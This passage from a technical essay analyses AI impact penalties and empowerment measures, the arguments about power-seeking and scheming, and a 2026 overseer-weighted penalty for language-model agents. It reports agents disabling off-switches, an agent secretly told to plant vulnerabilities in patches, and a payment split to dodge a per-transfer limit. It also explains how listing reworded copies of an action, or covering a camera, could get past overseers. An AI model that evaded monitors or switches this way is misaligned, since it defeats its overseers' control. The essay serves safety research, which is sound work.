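Unreachability passes *Sushi* only because the starting state is unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and has no influence. It fails *Box* because the short path and the safe detour both make the starting state unreachable, so both get the same penalty. The failures in *Vase* come from the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to put the vase back, as in *Offset*.

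In another test with an off-switch and the inaction baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains.

Ignoring gains creates another problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment means a crash. So little is reachable after a crash that almost nothing the agent does counts as a loss, and it could spill coffee in the car without a penalty. Attainable utility preservation has the opposite problem, since it penalises the steering itself.

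### Possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from a reason for caring about side effects at all: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown next task,

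β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^(steps needed to reach goal i),

where β is a weight, F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, and D is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before it. The paper sets F(i) to 1/|S|, so every state is an equally likely goal.

This reward alone encourages interference, since a future task might need the sushi that a customer is about to eat. In the paper's two-state example, the world moves irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents this. The agent has an incentive to prevent it whenever F(0) is greater than (1 − γ) · F(1). With γ = 0.99, the agent leaves the world alone only if people are at least a hundred times as likely to want state 1 as state 0.

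To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts each future task from the state that inaction would have led to. The real agent earns its reward only when both have reached the goal. If they need n and n′ steps in a predictable world, the reward is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′, which equals

γⁿ′ − max{γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0}.

The agent can't affect the first term, and the second, averaged over goals, is relative reachability. The paper proves that in a deterministic world this version never rewards interference. The proof compares the two agents one goal at a time, so it holds for any F and however the states are described. The guarantee doesn't extend to chance events. If a visitor knocks over the vase 10 percent of the time, the agent should leave the visitor alone on those occasions and still avoid breaking the vase on the others. That requires a baseline in which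 chance events turn out the same way as in the real world, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to get one outside a simulator.

In the gridworlds, the exact version with the baseline passed every test the researchers could run it on. Without the baseline, it took the sushi in every episode. A neural-network approximation, needed for larger worlds, interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. On a three-box puzzle, the approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

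The factor D also makes the method less sensitive to step length. Suppose the vase breaks at the very start. If a designer uses relative reachability with an inaction baseline, the agent pays d at every step until the episode ends, so cutting each step into ten makes the total roughly ten times larger. With D, the discounted weights on an episode of n steps are

(1 − γ) · (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿ = 1,

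so without discounting inside d itself, the broken vase costs d in total, however many steps there are.

### Copies, menus and stopping places

Cloning an action leaves reachability unchanged, as it does Q-values, if the agent can find the best policy. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a state with an astronomical number of actions, of which one leads to state A, one to state B, and all the others to state C. A learner that starts by acting at random will almost certainly never discover A or B. The agent in the 2018 experiments treated states as unreachable from each other until it had found a path between them, so enough copies of "wait" could make a reachable state look unreachable for a long time.

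Branching matters if the program counts each menu as a step. In the two-stage vase room, the robot picks "move" and then a route, so crossing takes two counted steps and the far side's reachability drops from 0.9 to 0.81. No physical time has passed at the extra menu. Comparing where the robot ends up with where it would have been had it waited gives these penalties:

| Description | Around | Through | Weight λ needed for the detour |
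|---|---|---|---|
| One menu, γ = 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.475 | above 0.234 |
| Two menus, γ = 0.9 per menu | 0.086 | 0.453 | above 0.273 |
| Two menus, γ = 0.949 per menu | 0.048 | 0.475 | above 0.234 |

With λ = 0.25, the robot spares the vase under the first description and breaks it under the second. Replacing the discount factor 0.9 with its square root, 0.949, restores the old values, but only if every action now takes two menu choices. If the robot can also turn the vase with a single menu choice, the reachability of a turned vase rises from 0.9 to 0.949. Discounting by clock time avoids this problem.

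Undiscounted reachability also avoids this problem, since it doesn't count steps. But it doesn't penalize changes that the agent could reverse. A robot could pile all the furniture against the door and leave it there, and the penalty would be zero as long as the robot could put everything back.

Even without discounting, branching can change the average by adding states to the list. The program may count "has chosen to move but not yet picked a route" as a state. If it does so only while the vase is whole, because the routes no longer differ once it is broken, there are six states and the penalty for breaking the vase is 4/6 instead of 2/4. The designer should therefore average only over physical states.

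A coarse list of actions causes the opposite problem, because it can leave out places where the robot could stop. Suppose the detour passes a window, and breaking the vase also topples a bookcase that blocks the detour. If the robot's only actions are complete crossings, no state has it standing at the window. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 2/4, and losing access to the window adds nothing. If the actions let the robot stop at the window, three of five states are lost and the penalty is 3/5. With six stopping places along the detour, the penalty is 8/10, and it approaches 1 as more are added.

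### Three ways to turn a vase

Relative reachability gives every state on the list the same weight, so it applies the principle of indifference to states instead of actions. Suppose the robot has always been able to turn the intact vase to face the door, the window or the wall, and the designer now records which way the vase faces. The robot has two possible positions and the vase has four possible conditions (three intact, one broken), which makes eight states. Breaking the vase makes six of them unreachable, so the penalty rises from 2/4 to 6/8, although the robot's abilities haven't changed.

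Adding detail doesn't always raise the penalty. A lamp that the robot can switch on and off doubles both the number of states and the number lost, so the penalty for breaking the vase stays at one half. Halpern and Koller found that a single uniform distribution is preserved under translation in this case. If the robot can't reach the switch, half the states on the list were never reachable, and the penalty falls to 2/8. Ten such unreachable lamps would reduce it to 1/2048.

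If only the scale changes, the designer can correct for it with λ. In the plain vase room, the order of the two routes can't reverse, because going through loses some states and going around loses none. The order can reverse when each route does a different kind of damage. Suppose one route breaks a vase and the other permanently stains a carpet, both earn the same reward, and the robot's position doesn't matter.

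| Extra detail on the list | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for staining the carpet |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| three orientations of the whole vase | 6/8 | 4/8 |
| three positions of the clean carpet | 4/8 | 6/8 |

The robot stains the carpet under the second description and breaks the vase under the third, for every positive λ.

The method of future tasks gives the same numbers, since its F(i) = 1/|S| is the same weight. The random auxiliary goals of attainable utility preservation also give the same numbers. The chance that breaking the vase lowers the best attainable score under such a goal rises from 2/4 with four states to 6/8 with eight, and the average drop in that score rises from 0.13 to 0.22.

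One repair is to split the old state's weight equally among the three orientations, so that each gets 1/12 and the penalty for breaking the vase is 6/12, as before. For random goals, the designer could give similar states similar numbers, so that a vase facing the door gets nearly the same number as one facing the wall. Both repairs require the designer to judge which differences matter.

Krakovna and colleagues propose a variant that uses similarity, for worlds so large that the agent can rarely reach one exact state. The agent gets partial credit for coming close, equal to e^(−δ) at distance δ from the target. The counting problem remains. If a broken vase is at distance 1 from a whole one in any orientation, the penalty for breaking it is 0.32 on the four-state list and 0.47 on the eight-state list, because the formula still averages over targets and the vase is whole in six of the eight.

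Describing everything as finely as possible doesn't solve the problem either. In the real world, going around the vase leaves the air molecules in different places than waiting does, and the difference may never go away. With fine enough states, no state that was reachable after waiting is reachable after any other action, so going around the vase gets the same penalty as breaking it. If the list has only one state, every penalty is zero.

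### Counting goals to predict power-seeking

Turner and colleagues use a similar count, but to find out which actions are optimal for most goals and whether intelligent agents would therefore tend to seek power. They shuffle which state gets which reward in a reward function. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many shuffled versions as its alternative is. In their example of a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately because that would reduce the available options.

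The theorems compare sets of possible paths through the states, so copying an action changes nothing. Whether the list of states matters depends on the comparison. An agent in a room with an intact vase can do everything it could do after breaking it, and more, so extra detail about the vase can't make breaking it the better way to keep options open. But extra detail can change the result when the choice is between separate places. Suppose one corridor leads to a single room where the agent can rest, another leads to two such rooms, and only where it rests matters in the long run. The second corridor is best for two thirds of the shuffled goals. If the designer lists four corners of the single room as separate states, the first corridor leads to four of the six resting places and becomes best for two thirds of the goals.

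The paper also defines an agent's *power* in a state as its average ability to achieve goals, after subtracting the reward for being in that state. If rewards are independent and random between 0 and 1, an agent in a state it cannot leave has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two resting places has 2/3, and one that can choose among k places has k/(k + 1). So power also increases when one resting place is described as three.

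Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when they say "most", they count every shuffled version equally, although some may be more likely to arise in practice. They also note that designers usually try to write a good reward function. Thorstad examines how far such results bear on the risk from AI in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow gives each possible world an independent random value with the same mean and asks what a superintelligent agent with those desires would choose. When there are only two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and choices that lead to further choices. Suppose the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes in all, it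 takes the first with probability 1/5. If the first prize comes in four colours and the agent can pick one, the probability rises to 4/8.

Gallow doesn't infer that such an agent would protect its own life. If surviving a round of Russian roulette always brings another choice, the same bias favours playing. Gallow also sees a natural way to spread probability over desires but not over the decisions an agent might face, so some of the results hold only for particular decisions.

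In Gallow's preferred setup, a world includes which action the agent chose, because a real agent might care about that. As a result, cloning an action again changes how likely the agent is to choose it. If "wait", "around" and "through" each lead to one world, the agent chooses "through" with probability 1/3. Listing "through" twice creates two worlds that the agent may value differently, which raises the probability to 1/2. Relative reachability avoids this only because its states don't record which copy of an action the robot used.

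### The dispute over counting arguments

Some arguments about dangerous AI count goals directly. Joe Carlsmith discussed one in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims to gain power later. According to this argument, many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while far fewer would make it behave well sincerely, so if both kinds of AI do well in training, training will probably produce a schemer.

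Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). An argument of the same form would show that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on anything new, because far more networks do that than generalise. Yet trained networks do generalise, and Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for the error, since training doesn't draw networks from a uniform distribution. *Counting arguments in AI safety* explicitly connects this to Bertrand's chord, arguing that there is no correct way to spread probability over goals without knowing the process that generates them.

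Critics conceded that a uniform distribution over goals is a bad model of training, but some thought a looser version of the argument was still weak evidence. Someone who knew the faults of the principle of indifference, but had never seen a network trained, should arguably have given memorisation a substantial probability. Another reply was that there are many ways to describe the space of possible minds, and under almost all of them, minds that value human happiness take up little of the space. This repeats Shackel's regress, because "almost all" is also a count and requires its own weights. Belrose answered the complaint that "no evidence" was too strong by saying the phrase is fair when the evidence is negligible. Belrose added that the counting argument might survive under a restricted principle of indifference combined with the view that goals are real things inside a network, which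 is why the essay also argues against that view.

Belrose and Pope's objection is strong against a prediction about which goals training selects, because that is a matter of fact. It doesn't refute an impact penalty in the same way, because a designer who gives equal weight to eight states isn't claiming that people will want each of them equally often. But the penalty is still a bad standard if it leads a robot to stain the carpet because somebody recorded the orientation of a vase.

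### Where the weights could come from

As a remedy, Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 to give each state a weight, since people care much more about reaching some states than others. In 2020 they proposed a distribution over future tasks. Human feedback could supply the weights or the distribution. If people put 0.9 of the weight on states with a whole vase, the penalty for breaking it is 0.9 whether the list has one orientation or fifty, as long as the orientations share that weight.

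The obvious objection is that designers wanted impact penalties so that they wouldn't have to say what people value. Turner invited such objections in a 2019 discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Krakovna's greatest concern was that a penalty ignoring human values would mostly respond to irrelevant things such as heat and the positions of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive molecules would avoid some of this, but people would want it to notice poisonous gases that they can't perceive themselves.

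Another participant thought a workable penalty would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge it. Getting that description might take as much human input as learning people's values directly, in which case the penalty would be unnecessary. Rohin Shah had written in a March 2019 newsletter that it is hard for a penalty to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still allow useful work.

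Krakovna thought a penalty was worth having if designing it was easier than learning everything people value, and that independence from human values wasn't important in itself. Choosing a broad enough set of goals might be easier. Krakovna's example was a method that learns weights just from the state of the world when the agent starts. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings as they like them, so an intact vase in a busy room suggests that somebody has been careful. The method needs no human feedback, but it uses the starting state as its baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues expect this to cause interference when the surroundings change by themselves.

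A designer can use one part of relative reachability without choosing any weights. If one route makes unreachable every state that another route does, plus at least one more, its penalty is higher under any set of positive weights. A rule that rejects only such routes would send the robot around the vase with either the four-state list or the eight-state list. That rule would not settle a choice between the vase and the carpet.

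## Empowerment as a measure of influence

*Empowerment* measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. It describes a single situation, whereas relative reachability compares two. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a general motive for animals and robots that have no particular task. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they write that it quantifies the options "available and visible to the organism".

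The definition starts from *mutual information*. For an action A and a later state S,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the entropy of the state and H(S | A) is the average entropy that remains once we know the action. If a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go around the vase or through it, the result is uncertain by 1 bit until we learn its choice, and then not at all. The action therefore carries 1 bit. If the vase broke half the time whatever the robot did, the robot's choice would carry no information about the vase.

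Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the highest value that any way of choosing can achieve:

E(s) = max I(A; S′),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on the actions available in s. In a world without chance, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction *Empowerment*, this is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent's sensors can tell apart. In the vase room, one step can leave the robot on the near side, on the far side with the vase intact, or on the far side with the vase broken, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

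### Penalising influence

Most researchers who use empowerment want agents to increase it. Salge and colleagues compare it to owning a corkscrew, which people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing empowerment instead. They would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there.

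"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains why penalizing empowerment wouldn't quite work. If an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses, that choice counts as one bit, the same as a switch for one lamp. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at its maximum, even if it affects nothing but the notebook. Over ten steps in the vase room, the notebook could contain any of 3¹⁰ sequences, or 15.8 bits, while the room can end up in only four states, or 2 bits.

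"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lastly objects that an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it. This happens in the vase room. After the detour, the robot can again wait, go around or go through, so it still has 1.58 bits of empowerment. After breaking the vase, it can only wait or cross, so it has 1 bit. The detour then scores 0.9 − 1.58λ and breaking the vase scores 1 − λ, so any positive λ strengthens the robot's incentive to break it.

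A designer could instead penalise the absolute difference between empowerment after an action and empowerment after waiting. This difference is 0 for the detour and 0.58 for going through, so the robot spares the vase if λ is above 0.17. But the million houses still count for no more than the lamp, and a gain in options can now cancel a loss. If breaking the vase also opened a cupboard that the robot could enter, it would have three outcomes again and no penalty. Attainable utility preservation avoids this cancelling by taking the absolute change for each goal separately.

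### Sensitivity to the action encoding

*Conservative Agency* dismisses the 2016 proposal because empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", but gives no argument or example. The table tests this claim on the robot's first step in the vase room.

| Description | Information if all entries are equally likely | Empowerment | Empowerment if a log records the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
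| Three actions | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| "Through" listed twice | 1.50 bits | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| "Through" listed ten times | 0.82 bits | 1.58 bits | 3.58 bits |
| Coin toss between "around" and "through" added | 1.31 bits | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |

Cloning an action leaves empowerment unchanged, even in a noisy world. Copies have the same effects, so only their total probability matters, and the maximum already allows for every possible total. Adding the coin toss doesn't change empowerment either. If the robot replaces each coin toss by choosing "around" half the time and "through" the other half, the outcomes are just as varied and the action predicts them better. Merging identical actions and attainable utility preservation both failed the coin-toss test.

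The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to compute empowerment, usually starts by giving every action equal probability, then repeatedly shifts probability towards actions with distinctive results. With "through" listed twice, its first estimate is 1.5 bits. After one round, each copy has probability 1/6 and the estimate is 1.58 bits.

The charge is correct for measures that keep the equal weights. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) mentions a 2020 substitute for empowerment that uses the variance of the final states reached under a random policy. Cloning can change that variance.

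The criticism is also correct if the state includes a record of the action. Many robots log every command, and two copies of "through" leave different entries in the log, as they do in the scribe's notebook. The designer can prevent this by leaving the log out of the state, but then has to decide what else to leave out.

### How far ahead to look

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, contains a revised version of the passage, in which he objects that empowerment is "discontinuously sensitive to the arbitrary choice of horizon". The horizon is the number of steps, n, after which one looks at the state. For n-step empowerment, the agent chooses a sequence of n actions in advance, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing sequences.

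In the vase room, empowerment rises from 1.58 bits for one step to 2 bits for two, because the robot can then break the vase and come back. It stays at 2 bits for every longer horizon. Empowerment also levels off in any finite, deterministic world where waiting changes nothing, since a longer horizon can only add outcomes.

Without a waiting action, n-step empowerment may never converge as n grows. Turner and colleagues give a case in an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* where it depends on whether n is even or odd. For example, suppose a robot must move at every step and starts in a hallway with three rooms that lead only back to the hallway. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the three rooms (1.58 bits), but after an even number it is always in the hallway (0 bits).

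The appendix also shows that measuring only control over the state after n steps misses control over the path to it. Suppose a red and a blue corridor lead to two rooms. In one building each corridor leads to its own room, and in another both corridors lead to both rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit after one step and after two steps in both buildings, though the first allows only two paths and the second allows four. Turner and colleagues suggest that a measure based on whole trajectories might fix this.

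The action list does affect empowerment through the horizon. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) treats a sequence of n actions as a single higher-level action, which is harmless if the designer keeps track of the time. But if the designer adds "go through and come straight back" to the robot's list and still looks one entry ahead, empowerment rises from 1.58 to 2 bits. In the two-stage vase room, looking one menu ahead gives 0 bits, because choosing "move" doesn't yet move anything. Turner's later wording is therefore more accurate, since the list matters here only by setting how much time an entry covers.

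Measuring the horizon in seconds solves this problem but not the problem of refinement. For example, the robot in the long corridor moves forwards or backwards at 1 metre per second.

| Length of a step | Horizon of 16 steps | Horizon of 16 seconds | 16 seconds, position read to the nearest metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.1 bits | 4.1 bits | 4.1 bits |
| 0.25 seconds | 4.1 bits | 6.0 bits | 5.0 bits |
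| 0.01 seconds | 4.1 bits | 10.6 bits | 5.0 bits |

With a horizon of 16 steps, empowerment stays at 4.1 bits even when the robot can get only 16 centimetres away. If the horizon is 16 seconds instead, empowerment grows as the steps get shorter, because the robot can stop at more places. This growth levels off only if the sensors have limited resolution.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed horizon with a random one. The process stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the discount factor γ sets the expected horizon. The agent also chooses among *skills*, which are policies that can react to events, instead of fixed sequences of actions. For the robot in the hallway, this gives 0.75 bits when γ is 0.9, and the value approaches 0.79 as γ approaches 1, so it no longer alternates. The designer still has to rescale γ when the steps get shorter.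 Ji and colleagues give all skills equal weight and prove that this loses no generality, because the maximum is taken over what each skill does and several skills can share one behaviour.

### Which outcomes count as different

Empowerment depends on which states the designer distinguishes, much as relative reachability with equal weights does. If two paths through the vase scatter the shards differently and the sensors register the difference, the robot has four possible outcomes and its empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot covers its camera and has no other sensors, its empowerment is 0 bits, although it can still break the vase. Under a penalty based on sensor readings, the robot could easily score well by covering its camera.

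Noise reduces the effect of near-duplicates. If the sensors confuse the two patterns of shards a quarter of the time, empowerment is 1.65 bits, and it falls smoothly to 1.58 as the patterns become impossible to tell apart. Merging identical actions did not allow this gradual change, because it treated two actions as either the same or different.

Continuous actions require some noise, because without it an action can set a real number with unlimited precision and the information is infinite. Salge and colleagues warn that empowerment in a noiseless simulation can be as large as the logarithm of the number of actions on the list, a value they call meaningless. Rounding the state to a grid avoids infinite values but introduces errors. If positions are rounded to whole numbers, an agent that moves 0.2 units per step seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, because from 1.5 it can reach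 positions that round to two different numbers.

The usual solution is to add random noise to the outcome. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning for mobile robots, derives that when the noise has standard deviation ε, empowerment equals a term that doesn't depend on the noise minus ln(ε√(2πe)). If ε is small, changing it therefore shifts every state's empowerment equally and doesn't affect which state ranks highest.

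The ranking can still depend on where the designer adds the noise. The robot that picks a heading up to 45 degrees to either side can cross the vase's line anywhere along 2 metres when it starts 1 metre away, and anywhere along 4 metres when it starts 2 metres away. With a centimetre of noise in the crossing point, its empowerment is about 5.6 bits at the nearer position and 6.6 bits at the farther one. If the noise is in the heading instead, its empowerment is the same at both positions. Changing coordinates alone leaves mutual information unchanged, so the difference comes from the choice of noise.

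### The empowerment of language-model agents

Ji and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, which an agent could have, from effective empowerment, the information that a particular policy's choices actually carry. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates effective empowerment from recorded text, averaging over the states the agent visits. The paper proposes this estimate as an indicator of capability, on the grounds that an agent with more influence over its future can earn more reward on average if rewards are uniformly distributed.

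As an impact measure, this quantity would miss damage that an agent always causes. A robot that always goes through the vase makes a completely predictable choice, so its actions carry 0 bits of information. Cloning an action, for example by listing a tool twice, doesn't change the estimate if the model splits its old rate of use between the two names, but it can if the model then uses the tool more often.

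High potential empowerment doesn't guarantee large effects either. Ji and colleagues prove that if a world has finitely many states and the distribution of rewards favours no direction, potential empowerment sets a lower limit on how much an agent can gain by adapting to an unknown reward. But with continuous states, empowerment can be unlimited while the gain is arbitrarily small. This generalises the objection about the scribe.

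### Measures of human power

Heitzig and Potham measure the power of people instead of the agent's, and they want an AI to increase it. For a person h, their measure is

power of h = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over possible goals g. C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would reach g if they tried, according to the AI's model of human behaviour. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so that two certain options count for more than four that each work half the time.

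In a 2025 gridworld experiment, a locked door separated a person from the rest of the grid. A robot trained only to increase the person's power fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The accompanying analysis predicts that a robot that expects to be useful will usually let people pause it, but will probably disable a button that destroys it.

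Measuring people's power partly answers the objection about the million houses. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) combines individuals' power using a formula that gives more weight to people with less of it. With the weighting Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, if each of a million people has 5 bits and a blackout costs everyone 1 bit, the total falls by 1 bit. If only one person loses 1 bit, the total falls by about 0.0000014 bits.

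The 2026 paper derives its formulas from stated conditions, and three of those for individual power are forms of invariance or additivity:

- Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.
- Multiplying every C(g) by the same factor, as a delay would, never changes which of two situations gives the person more power.
- If two situations don't affect each other, the person's power in both together is the sum of the two.

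Under the first condition, lamps that the robot can't switch on add nothing to the sum. This fixes a fault of relative reachability, where ten such lamps almost eliminated the penalty for a broken vase. The second condition covers an extra menu only if the menu delays every goal equally. In the two-stage vase room, the menu delays the two crossings but not waiting, so the second condition doesn't cover it.

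None of the conditions covers cloning. Copies have no effect for people who never make mistakes, but the paper also models people who choose by the Boltzmann rule, as in the example of the red and blue buses. Suppose a person has three buttons with three different results, and the right button gets eight times the weight of each wrong one. The person then succeeds 80 percent of the time, and with ζ = 2 their power is 0.94 bits. A second copy of one button reduces their power to 0.89 bits, and ten copies reduce it to 0.39, because the person presses the copied button by mistake more often. This reduction is reasonable if the extra buttons are really on the panel, but not if the AI's model lists one button under several names.

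Heitzig and Potham use the same rule to show that their robot wouldn't overwhelm people with choices. It would offer this person about seven buttons with different results, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible.

Describing the world in finer detail can still change the measure. Suppose a person can eventually bring about any of the vase room's four states, each state is a possible goal, and there is no discounting. Breaking the vase then reduces the person's power from 2 bits to 1. If the model also records which of three ways the intact vase faces, and the person can turn it, breaking it reduces their power from 3 bits to 1. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham rejected single states as goals partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". In their 2026 paper, they note that a separately chosen list of goals can also distort the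 measure, since some goals come in many more variations than others. In the appendix, they consider fixing this by making every state a goal, which brings back the problem with refinement.

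## A 2026 impact penalty for language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents rarely have Q-values to build a penalty from, because nobody has written down the states of, for example, an office network, or a reward for every goal an agent might pursue there. Overman and Bayati keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace its Q-values with any numerical scores the designer can get, such as ratings from a weaker model. They also adjust the penalty weight while the agent is running.

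### Scores instead of Q-values

At each decision, the agent proposes a few candidate actions and rates the usefulness U(s, a) of each. The list always includes a baseline action a₀, which the designer specifies for every state. Several *overseers* then give each candidate a score qᵢ(s, a). An overseer can be a small language model, a rule that looks for dangerous code, or a real Q-value. The penalty is

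Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

and the system takes the candidate with the highest U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a), or the baseline if there is a tie. Because of the absolute value, an action that every overseer rates as safer than the baseline gets a penalty too.

Listing a candidate action twice changes nothing if its scores are fixed, but a language model's ratings can vary from one run to the next. Suppose the penalty for a dangerous action is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the overseers rate each copy separately. A single copy gets the lowest penalty a third of the time, but at least one of five copies gets it 87 percent of the time. An agent that writes its own list could therefore get a dangerous action through by listing enough reworded copies of it.

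### Adjusting the weight

The designer chooses a target α for the average loss, such as 5 percent of decisions having a bad outcome. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η · (ℓ − α),

where η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a good one lowers it by 0.005. The rule comes from *conformal decision theory*, which tunes decisions from past errors without assuming anything about how situations arise.

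Adding up the updates gives the guarantee. After T decisions, the average loss equals α plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. Let λ̄ be the weight above which the agent takes the baseline in every state. If the baseline never causes a loss, λ can rise at most one step past λ̄, so

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T,

where λ₀ is the initial weight. If λ̄ is 2, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the average can be up to 21 percentage points above the target after 100 decisions, but only one point above it after 2,100.

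The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But it requires that the system observes the losses (Overman and Bayati prove weaker versions for noisy and delayed reports), that the baseline is always harmless, and that every other candidate has a positive penalty. If the overseers give a harmful script the same scores as the baseline, no λ can block it.

### Planted vulnerabilities and text games

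The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick patch in 1 to 4 turns of tool use, a medium one, and a thorough one in 9 to 12 turns. The quick patch served as the baseline. With probability 1/2, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security vulnerability in the thorough patch. Ten overseers, each a separate run of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, rated every patch after seeing four random files from the project.

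| Rule | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The results track the targets, but the controller would achieve this with almost any positive penalty. A better test of the overseers is to compare them with random choice. Using the thorough patch for a random 9 percent of issues and the quick one for the rest would also give 5 percent vulnerable patches and solve about 13.5 percent of issues. A random mix with 21 percent vulnerable patches would solve about 18.5 percent. The overseers' ratings therefore raise the share of issues solved by only about one percentage point.

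In a text game with about five choices at a time, a 10 percent target led to a violation rate of 10.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for an unconstrained agent. The average reward fell from 54 to 49. The game has no "do nothing" choice, so the baseline was the choice with the fewest ethical violations.

### What counts as one action

None of the formulas specify how much an action contains. An action could be a token, a message, a tool call, or a script that makes hundreds of calls. Agents usually make a separate structured request for each tool call. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes this format as "a design choice, not a necessity" for models that can write code.

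The number of calls can also depend on which tools the agent has. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares two runs of the same model on the same task, saving a note. With only a command line, the agent spent ten steps dealing with an apostrophe in the text. With a file-writing tool, it saved the note in one call. A penalty summed over calls could be much larger for the first run, although both runs completed the task.

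Rules that apply to single actions have the opposite weakness. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older models a limit of $1,000 per transfer and told them not to split payments to get around it. In one example, an agent that was asked to send $2,000 made two transfers of $1,000. An overseer that checks each transfer against the limit would find nothing unusual.

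### Tidying a folder

Suppose an agent has to tidy a folder. It can sort the files by moving them into a holding folder in two calls and putting them back in order in three more. Or it can permanently delete old files in five calls. A single overseer scores how easily the owner could find everything if the agent stopped at a given point. The baseline is to stop.

| Plan | Score at the start and after each call | Total penalty as five calls | Penalty as one script |
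|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 8, 6, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Delete | 8, 7.4, 6.8, 6.2, 5.6, 5 | 3 | 3 |

The agent rates the complete sorting script at 5, the deletion script at 6 and stopping at 0. With the impact penalty, sorting scores 5 − λ and deletion scores 6 − 3λ. If the agent chooses between complete scripts, it therefore sorts when λ is between 0.5 and 5, and stops when λ is above 5.

If the agent chooses one call at a time, each sorting call has a usefulness of 1 and each deletion has a usefulness of 1.2. The first sorting call then scores 1 − 2λ, and the first deletion scores 1.2 − 0.6λ. The agent deletes when 0 ≤ λ < 2 and stops when λ ≥ 2, so no non-negative λ makes it sort.

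When the controller chooses λ, with a target of 5 percent and a loss of 1 for each decision to delete, both versions of the agent meet the target. With scripts, λ settles near 0.5, and the agent deletes files from about one folder in twenty and sorts the others. With separate calls, λ settles near 2, and the agent deletes a file in about one decision in twenty and otherwise stops, so it never sorts a folder.

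Penalizing the halfway state is reasonable if the agent might crash there, as with the detour behind the sofa. But Q-values would have distinguished the two plans even if each call were assessed separately. After moving the files into the holding folder, the agent can still put them in order, so the attainable value of "the owner can find everything" hardly changes, whereas deleting a file lowers it permanently. Arbitrary scores don't have this advantage unless the overseers consider what the agent could still do afterwards. The software experiment avoided the problem because its overseers rated finished patches.

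### What calibration can repair

If a new description multiplies every penalty by five, the controller automatically lowers the weight until the agent makes the same choices as before. If the designer also divides λ₀ and η by five, the agent behaves identically from the first decision.

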